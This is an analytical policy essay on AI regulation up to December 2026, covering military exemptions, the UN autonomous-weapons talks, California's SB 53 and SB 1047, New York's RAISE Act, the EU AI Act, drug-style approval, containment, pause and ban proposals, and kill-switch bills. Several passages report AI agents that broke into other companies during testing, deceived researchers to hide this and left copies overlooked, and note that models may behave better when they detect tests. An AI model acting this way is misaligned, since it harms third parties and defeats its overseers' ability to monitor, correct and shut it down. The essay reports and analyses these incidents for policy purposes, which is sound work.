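Governments carry out most of the surveillance and autonomous warfare that Hinton warned about, and they also write the rules. The AI Act restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, but makes exceptions for finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. It does not cover systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", a European Commission phrase quoted in Encompass' *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe*. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* finds that the most far-reaching civil AI laws generally contain similar exemptions.

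Hinton criticised the European exemption in June 2025 on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, complaining that governments are willing to regulate companies and people but not themselves. He had told the BBC a year earlier that he wanted something like the Geneva Conventions for military AI, but did not expect it until after very nasty things had happened. The EU had a legal reason for its exemption, since its treaties leave national security to each member state. His complaint is easier to test in the UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons, where states could have agreed to restrict themselves.

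The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on possible rules. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, describes these weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts if a person has told it in advance what kind of target to look for.

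The draft would forbid armies to use such a weapon when they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time. To detect violations, however, the draft relies on each state to investigate its own conduct, even though an army that broke the rules would often be the only witness.

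The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) welcomed a later version as a basis for negotiations but found two serious gaps. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objects that the text did not ban weapons that target people directly and no longer limited targets to those that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. That limit matters because a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the time a drone strikes it.

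The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes and the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It argued that the laws of war already apply to these weapons, that the weapons might even reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

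The member states had to decide in November whether to negotiate a treaty. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, proposed negotiations, and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted them to begin in 2026. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

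On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years to work out an instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that states will decide whether the instrument is binding only after it is drafted. This strongly supports Hinton's claim about governments, at least about those with the most advanced armies. Willing states could write their own treaty, as they did for landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty.

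Hinton earlier called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Executive Brief's *Geoffrey Hinton says Ukraine made military AI “more complicated”*, but his position may have since become less simple. A country under invasion would take a great risk by giving up such weapons if the invader did not.

### The case for starting with uses

A legislature can ban nudification without a forecast, because it can point to victims, describe what happened to them and forbid that. Michael McNamara, who helped steer such a ban through the European Parliament, made this case in the Parliament's *AI Act*, saying that the apps "impact real people, overwhelmingly women". Later evidence can also show whether the law is working, such as a fall in the number of schools reporting fake pictures of pupils.

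Use-based rules also apply to weak models. Someone can make a sexual deepfake or a convincing voice clone with a small, years-old model that a law limited to frontier models would not cover. Use-based rules will also apply to future models unless legislators tie the wording to one technique.

Laws against harmful uses usually require less of developers. The law punishes the person who sends a phishing email, so the developer does not have to guess which users are honest. Developers have more to do when legislators add a duty to prevent misuse, as the EU did with nudification. The EU added this duty because punishing users alone would have left the tools on sale and given people weaker protection.

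### Harms that a ban on uses cannot prevent

Punishment comes after the harm. This may be tolerable for a $9,000 fraud, because a bank can refund the victim and a conviction may discourage the next criminal, but nobody can reverse the harm of an epidemic. Making a biological weapon is already a serious crime in most countries, but the lone attacker Hinton fears may expect to die in the attack and have no reason to fear prison. Governments can still forbid earlier steps, such as buying dangerous genetic material without a check on the buyer, and enforce those rules before anyone is ill. They can do much less about what a person learns from a model running on a private computer.

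Loss of control is a different problem, because use-based rules depend on a person having chosen the harmful use. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no user had asked them to. Laws against hacking generally require that someone meant to get into a computer without permission, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant this. A tougher sentence for hacking with AI would not have deterred the agents or made the test environment more secure. To prevent similar break-ins, a law has to address how companies build and test their models.

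## Duties on developers before a model is released

Hinton has supported mild duties that require companies to test and judge their own models before release. He has also called for a strict duty that would require a regulator to approve a model before its release. As of December 2026, existing laws are much closer to the mild version.

### How a developer duty works

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it was the first American state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers every stage from training to accidents.

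SB 53 applies to a general-purpose model if the developer used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train it, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The calculation threshold is useful because a company can estimate the number before training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to build better models with less computing. They can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called *distillation* that Hinton helped to develop, and the law does not clearly count the large model's training towards the small one's total.

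Each large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how it decides whether a model poses a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
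- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The company, not the state, chooses the tests. It also decides what result would be dangerous and judges whether its model has reached that point. An earlier version of the bill, described in an analysis for the California State Assembly, would have required annual independent audits from 2030, giving the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped the audits and requires large developers only to describe their approach to outside evaluation and report how far outsiders took part.

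No official can stop a release either. The company must review its test results before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, and it must follow its own framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model above a certain level of danger, releasing one anyway breaks the law. However, the company can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore lets a company make weak commitments, though it makes them hard to break quietly.

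When it releases a model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses in-house, normally every three months. After a "critical safety incident", any frontier developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the appropriate authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the law starts with transparency to give legislators evidence for later rules.

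### One test for two dangers

SB 53 covers misuse and loss of control in the same definition, and a company can often test for both at once. Evaluators might put a model in a simulated office network and measure how far it can break in without help. If the model scores well, a criminal could use it to rob a real company, and an agent running on it could use the same skill to get out of its test environment. If the model fails even after evaluators have tried hard to bring out its abilities, both dangers are smaller.

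Safeguards against misuse and loss of control overlap much less than the tests for them do. A company can train the model to refuse criminal requests and close the accounts of customers who keep making them, but this does little about an agent that starts hacking without being asked. Strict limits on what an agent can access and human monitoring of its actions help with that danger, but they don't stop a criminal who subscribes to the model from misusing it. Some tests also apply mainly to one danger, such as testing whether AI helps a novice grow a virus for misuse, or whether a model hides its actions from its supervisors for loss of control.

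People who reject Hinton's forecast about superintelligence can still support testing models for hacking ability before release, because criminals could use that ability. They may object, however, to his call for funding to study deception by AI.

### Hinton and SB 1047

Hinton backed strict regulatory powers as early as May 2024, when he co-authored *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper in *Science* that the University of Oxford (2024) announced. The measures listed in SciTechDaily's *Leading AI Scientists Warn of Unleashing Risks Beyond Human Control* include licensing the development of exceptionally capable systems, halting their development when worrying abilities appear, and security that would keep out hackers working for governments.

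That summer he supported a much weaker measure, California's SB 1047. It would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked every year that the developer was complying.

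Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They stressed that companies would assess their own risks, would not need a licence or permission, and would not automatically be liable if a catastrophe happened. Bengio (2024) made a similar case in reply to Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who opposed the bill. In September Hinton also signed a statement, quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), saying it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm.

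Some investors had dismissed the dangers as science fiction. Bengio and colleagues replied that, if so, companies should not object to being held accountable for preventing them. This is a weak reply, because a company has to pay for protocols and auditors whether or not the danger is real. Their better argument was that nobody knew exactly when the risks would arrive, and that some might arrive within years.

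The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and ignored whether they were used in risky settings, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. He was right that small models can do harm, but a rule based on how models are used would not cover one that escapes from its developer's computers before anyone puts it to use. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, so the threshold alone can hardly have been the reason for his veto.

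In December 2024, three months after the veto, Hinton called in a BBC interview for regulation that would force companies to do more safety research. He said the profit motive was "not going to be sufficient to make sure they develop it safely" (quoted in Common Dreams). He and Bengio also signed *The Merits of SB 813*, an open letter supporting another California bill, which proposed that state-approved private bodies should certify AI models.

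None of the laws that followed specifies how much safety research a company must do. They may encourage research indirectly, since a company that has to publish its risk assessments will not want to publish bad ones. The pressure would be much stronger if a company had to show that a model was safe before selling it.

### How the laws compare

New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act also put duties on developers. The table compares them with the two California measures.

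| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Commission has enforced the duties since August 2026 |
| Models covered | Above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and $100 million | Above 10<sup>26</sup>, with most duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 | All general-purpose models, with stricter duties presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> |
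| Who judges the tests | Developer, with yearly outside audits | Developer | Developer | Developer, but the Commission can evaluate the model itself |
| What can block a release | A legal ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Developer's own framework | Developer's own framework | Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |

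New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature narrow it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended version copies much of SB 53. It also cuts the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

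New York went further than California in one respect. A new office in the state's financial regulator will be able to add reporting duties without waiting for the legislature, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This could matter more than the difference between the 72-hour and 15-day reporting deadlines, because when the office learns of a new kind of accident, it can start asking every developer about it.

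The state laws may not last. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one and a court can strike one down. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. Both states can let a company meet their incident-reporting rules by obeying a federal rule, though California requires the federal rule to be at least roughly as strict as its own.

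European law has stronger penalties than California's. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for one violation, which is no more than 0.2% of the revenue of any company the law counts as large. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk must test the models (including by attacking them as a hostile user would), reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

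It isn't clear whether these duties cover the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the companies could argue that their agents escaped during such work. If the Commission accepts this argument, Europe's strictest duties will not apply until after one of the most dangerous stages.

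### Should AI need approval like a new drug?

On 6 October 2026 Hinton said on a podcast that AI should need approval, as drugs do. Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, calls this an "FDA-style approval system", after the US Food and Drug Administration. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton reasoned that a company cannot simply invent a drug and sell it. It must first convince the FDA, which takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and he thought AI should face at least that much. He had heard the idea at a closed briefing for US senators, according to 虎嗅网.

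Requiring approval before release, as Hinton proposes, would reverse the burden of proof. A company would have to show that its model was safe enough, and independent experts would check. SB 53 lets a company release a model unless its own rules forbid it, which leaves somebody else to show afterwards that the model was dangerous. Companies sometimes hold back a model voluntarily. When Hinton spoke, OpenAI had just shelved its newest model because tests raised doubts about whether it followed users' instructions and stayed within its permissions, but a rival under more financial pressure might have released such a model.

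The comparison with drugs is less helpful for deciding what to test. A drug trial measures what a fixed dose of a fixed substance does to people with a particular illness, and the FDA approves the drug for that illness if the benefits outweigh the risks. The same general-purpose model may tutor a child, write a company's software and answer questions about viruses, so there is no single benefit to weigh against the risk. Developers also change their models and connect them to new tools far more often than a drug company changes a pill.

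Drug trials also support a statistical inference that works badly for AI. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them has a certain side effect, researchers can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of patients, so by the same rule, three million harmless test conversations would suggest that fewer than one in a million goes wrong. But the rule holds only if the people in the trial resemble those who will take the drug later. Criminals do not send typical requests, and they keep trying until something works. A model that can detect a test may also behave better during it than afterwards.

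A regulator could instead require a *safety case*, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms already write safety cases in some countries. An AI company would list the dangers its model might pose. For each one, it would show either that the model lacks the necessary ability or that the safeguards hold up when skilled people attack them. Independent evaluators would then look for mistakes. The regulator could also approve a model in stages, first for testing in isolation, then for a few customers, and only later for the public. A company would have to return to the regulator when it gave the model a substantial new ability.

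This fits general-purpose models better than a single verdict of "safe", but regulators still need a way to judge the evidence. They can probably assess whether a model gives useful advice on making weapons, but no one yet has a reliable test of whether a model would resist human control if it had the chance. A strict regulator might therefore approve nothing, and a lenient one might approve models on weak evidence. Hinton accepts that AI could help test other AI, but in 虎嗅网's account he thinks people must decide which risks society will accept.

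### Accidents before release

Even strict approval before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI was still testing the agents. Hinton seems to recognise the problem. 虎嗅网 reports him as saying that a model stored in a file does nothing by itself, and that the real risk begins when a company runs it to test it. In this respect, testing a model is more like working with live viruses than developing a pill, because a virus can escape from the laboratory. Biologists who work with live viruses have to follow containment rules long before any vaccine is ready to sell.

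On 13 October, a week after the podcast, Hinton and about 400 other scientists from 34 countries published an open letter about containment. The letter came after Meta and Google had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in disclosing that their models had hacked other companies. The signatories proposed an international body to set containment standards for AI capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious incidents (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). Until that body exists, they want developers to use strong isolation, including "airgapping (disconnecting from the internet)" (The Canadian Press, *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*, 2026). They also want companies to report every security incident in which containment fails, and the reports to become public eventually so that others can learn from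 them (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

SB 53 requires much less. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers four situations:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- developers lose control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
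- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The July break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only SB 53's clause on deception could have applied. Hinton says that the agents deceived researchers to hide what they had done. OpenAI could have argued that this deception did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. The clause also excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. If an agent broke into another company's computers and didn't try to hide it, SB 53 might not require a report.

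The reports California does receive may not help other laboratories much. They are exempt from the state's public records law, and from January 2027 officials will publish only anonymous totals once a year. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how an agent escaped could teach a criminal how to break in. But a laboratory that uses the same faulty software needs to know which software is at fault. The signatories' word "eventually" is a sensible compromise if it means after companies have fixed the flaw.

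Yann LeCun did not sign the letter. He has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential risk. That is a weak reason to oppose the letter, because containment standards address engineering failures. A better objection is that isolation makes tests less realistic. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent behaves on the internet must eventually connect it or build a convincing imitation, which a capable model may detect. Isolation is therefore most useful for the first tests of a new model, when the company knows least about it.

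The proposed body also has no power yet. A month before the letter, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary White House accord on safety measures, which has no formal means of enforcement. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate testing and release and collect incident reports. Governments would have to give such a board access to companies' private records. Even sharing models with an ally's testers has been contentious. Only two days before the letter, the Trump administration lifted a block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models.

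### Open weights and rules in one country

Approval and incident reports both rely on the developer having some control over the model after its release. If customers misuse a model on the company's own computers, the company can close their accounts, add safeguards or withdraw the model. It can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. Hinton objects to open weights because they make misuse easier. Somebody who downloads a finished model avoids the enormous expense of training one and, with a little more training, can stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

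Testing before release matters more for an open model, and evaluators should test it with its refusals removed. Under SB 53, letting others modify or copy a model counts as releasing it, so publishing the weights is a release. But the law does not forbid publishing them, and the developer still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

Safety is also part of the case for openness, since outsiders can examine an open model, defenders can adapt it, and wide access keeps a few companies from gaining too much control. Hospitals can run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone else. These benefits are substantial for most models, but they are harder to weigh against the danger of a model that could really help a novice make an epidemic virus, because the developer could never withdraw it after release.

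Chinese laboratories complicate any national rule by publishing the weights of models that are only months behind the best American ones. California can regulate a Chinese company that does business there, but it cannot remove copies from private computers. If an equally capable Chinese model is already available, stopping an American company from publishing its own prevents little misuse and may send users to the Chinese one. Reflection used similar reasoning when it judged the added danger of its model Beam by comparing it with a model that people could already use.

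SB 53 restricts this argument more tightly. A developer may disregard the risk from information that is already public in much the same form, but only if the source, such as a textbook, is not a general-purpose AI model. This stops a company from justifying its own release by pointing to a chatbot that another company has already released. The rule cannot stop a foreign company that ignores it, so a full solution for open models would need an agreement that includes China.

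National rules can help even without foreign cooperation. If the strongest models are American and closed, and others take several months to match them, software companies have time to fix the flaws such models can find. Containment duties also help, because they can prevent a careless laboratory in San Francisco from letting an agent escape, regardless of what anyone has published in China.

### The burden on small firms and the influence of large ones

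Opponents of SB 1047 warned that it would drive startups out of California. Bengio and colleagues replied that hardly any startup could afford the $100 million it took to train a covered model, and that large companies would not abandon the world's fifth-largest economy over basic safety tests. Their reply is convincing for companies that train frontier models but less so for startups that build on them, which might lose a free model if its developer decided that publishing weights had become too risky. Hinton's later proposal would be far more expensive, since approval would cost a billion dollars, twice the yearly revenue at which SB 53 treats a developer as large.

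Rules that are expensive to follow can benefit large companies, which can afford lawyers and evaluators that a new rival cannot. Large companies have also shaped the present rules, because SB 53 is built around safety frameworks that the main developers had already adopted voluntarily. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both California bills, similarly described SB 1047 in a press release from his office as a measure that "codifies commitments" companies had already made.

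Such a law would probably do little to change what those companies do. Its main effect is to stop them from quietly abandoning their commitments and to bind companies that made none. The history of these laws also shows little sign that large developers have used strict rules to shut out rivals. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the audits were dropped from SB 53, and New York cut its fines by 90%. Hinton complained in October that companies say they support reasonable regulation until somebody proposes a specific rule. His complaint fits this record better than the theory that they want heavy regulation.

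NetChoice, a technology trade group, had a more basic objection to SB 1047. Its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) said the bill's fundamental problem was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, likewise preferred targeted laws, such as those against deepfake pornography. On this view, a model is like an electric motor, which can power a saw or a wheelchair, and the law should deal with whoever uses it to hurt people. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) also still objected after the bill's author amended it, citing "substantial problems with the underlying construct".

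The motor comparison works for biased hospital software and cloned voices, where the hospital or the bank is well placed to prevent the harm, but it fails for escaped AI agents and engineered viruses, where the developer may be the only one able to act in time.

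## Limits on building superintelligence

A company that needs approval before it releases a model can still build and run a dangerous one in its own laboratory. People who fear that a superintelligence might escape from a laboratory want governments to limit what companies build as well as what they release. They have proposed four main measures.

### A pause, a pace limit, a ban and a shutdown power

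A *temporary pause* stops companies from training models above some level of ability for a set time. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause that would be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors. The letter also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly.

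Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people much or to act coherently by themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that studying them to learn about those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers could now learn a great deal from an extra year or two, because current models do misbehave.

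An *agreed limit on pace* lets models keep improving, but more slowly than they would under competition. A government could set such a limit by rationing computing power. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests making each company devote a minimum share of its computing power to outside customers and another share to safety research. If those shares were 60% and 20%, the company would have 20% left for making better models. If the customers' share were 100%, the company would have to leave idle any computing power its customers didn't use, and the limit would amount to a pause.

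A *ban until conditions are met* has no end date. In October 2025, a public statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The prohibition would not apply to other AI, and the statement didn't specify who would decide that the conditions had been met. Because experts are so divided, a ban that waited for consensus could last indefinitely.

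A *shutdown power* lets development continue until something goes wrong. An official can then order the company to slow a system down or switch it off, and the company must already have built the means to do so. This interferes least with research, but it works only if people notice the problem while they can still stop the system.

### Do Hinton's positions fit together?

Hinton did not sign the 2023 letter. In May 2023 he told CNN that people in China would continue if people in America stopped, and that it would be very hard to check. Later that month he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which proposed no limit on development. In October 2025 he joined the call to prohibit superintelligence. Wood reports that in September 2026 Hinton called Amodei's warning sensible and said it would be foolish to build systems more intelligent than people before anyone knew how to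 control them. The following month Hinton said that development would not stop.

Hinton's positions are mostly consistent. He can want a ban and still predict that governments won't impose one, and signing a public call for a ban may make one slightly more likely. The ban in the 2025 statement would cover only superintelligence, and Amodei would slow development without halting it, so Hinton could support both and still expect AI to keep improving.

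Hinton rejected the six-month pause on the grounds that China would ignore it, but China might also ignore a ban on superintelligence. The best answer is that no government gains from a machine that takes control from it, so rivals have more reason to agree to limit superintelligence than to limit AI in general. But a government that thought it could control the machine, or suspected a rival of cheating, might build one anyway.

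### Amodei's three steps

Support for slowing down grew inside the companies. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow development if that ever became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it.

They wanted the government's help partly because of a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. A laboratory loses customers and investors to its rivals if it slows down alone, and gets ahead if it carries on while the rest slow down. So all the laboratories may carry on even if they would all prefer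 a general slowdown. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had also paused (Senator Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

Amodei published his own plan on 12 September. He gave two reasons for it. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the July attack on Hugging Face had shown him what badly behaved agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

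1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Companies would need government waivers to take the second, as Amodei conceded, because competition law generally prevents rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

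By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He now outlines a law that would also require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would set speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds its own successors without people. But he calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he believes careful companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely without really arguing for it.

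Others doubt that Amodei should be setting the terms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic first urged laboratories to slow down or pause in June, reportedly only days after it had filed to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead does have something to gain from a slower race, which is a good reason to let a government set the limit, but not to go without one.

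### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stricter measure on 3 September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence and would pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had rules and a way to review models. The agency would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban, and compare this sentence to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves them.

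The bill goes further than the statement Hinton signed. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, describes the ban as permanent, and only the pause would end when the agency was ready. Even a scientific consensus that superintelligence was safe would not lift the ban unless Congress changed the law.

### The shutdown bills

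Two other bills would create a shutdown power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Lieu's office, developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order developers to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

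According to Tom's Hardware, the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that took more than $100 million of computing to train. They would have 15 days to report certain incidents, including:

- unintended conduct by a model that kills ten or more people or does at least $100 million of damage
- sabotage of a lawful order to shut down
- hiding an ability from the people monitoring the model

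Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act on 16 September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it (Touchberry (2026), *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Paul said Congress needed more facts, and asked whether every search engine or drug-prescription tool would need a switch. Thresholds like those in the House bill would exempt most such tools, but a prescription tool that ran on a covered model would still stop working if the government shut that model down. The House bill partly allows for this. Its text, published by Representative Ted Lieu's office as the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), includes moving an operation to a backup or an earlier version of the AI among the possible measures, and mentions the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

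Sanders had arranged a private briefing that same day for senators of both parties. Stan lists the speakers as Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. No one was scheduled to speak from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, the four companies Kennedy's bill targeted. The briefing came too late to produce a law that autumn. Everett and Gold (2026) had reported that morning, in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that there was essentially no time left to act before the midterm elections.

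Hinton told CNN the same week that a kill switch would not work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). This follows from his view that people could not outwit a superintelligence. He thinks the real task is to make sure such a system never wants to do harm.

A shutdown switch could still be useful for weaker systems. For example, with a tested shutdown procedure, OpenAI might have found the copy of its research models that it overlooked in July.

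### A lawsuit, and where the proposals stand

Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November to block further development of the most advanced models, which Congress has not done. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings. Those warnings make it awkward for the companies to deny the danger. But California's main unfair-competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, which is easier to prove for a present harm than for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

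| Proposal | Kind of limit | Latest known step by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's three steps | Limit on pace | Evaluators at work in Anthropic, limits on pace still only proposed |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Permanent ban and temporary pause | Announced on 3 September, before its full text was public |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Shutdown power | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| Kennedy's bill | Shutdown power | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September |
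| Public Citizen's lawsuit | Halt ordered by a court | Filed on 12 November, undecided |

### Which systems would a ban forbid?

Sanders and Casar would ban any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This standard is much lower than requiring a system to greatly exceed people at nearly everything. A prosecutor could argue that the best models of 2026 already meet it, and if they do, the law would require destroying products that millions of people use. But under a very high standard, a system might not qualify until it was too capable for anyone to enforce the ban.

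They would also ban any system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". That ability is closer to what Hinton fears, but no one can safely test for it directly. Regulators would have to test for lesser abilities, such as hacking or evading shutdown, and judge from the results how close a system was to the banned one. Sanders's office has been inconsistent about how the law would treat systems that can subvert shutdown commands. Its announcement lists them among the systems to be banned, but according to the summary of the bill, the new agency would supervise the removal of that ability.

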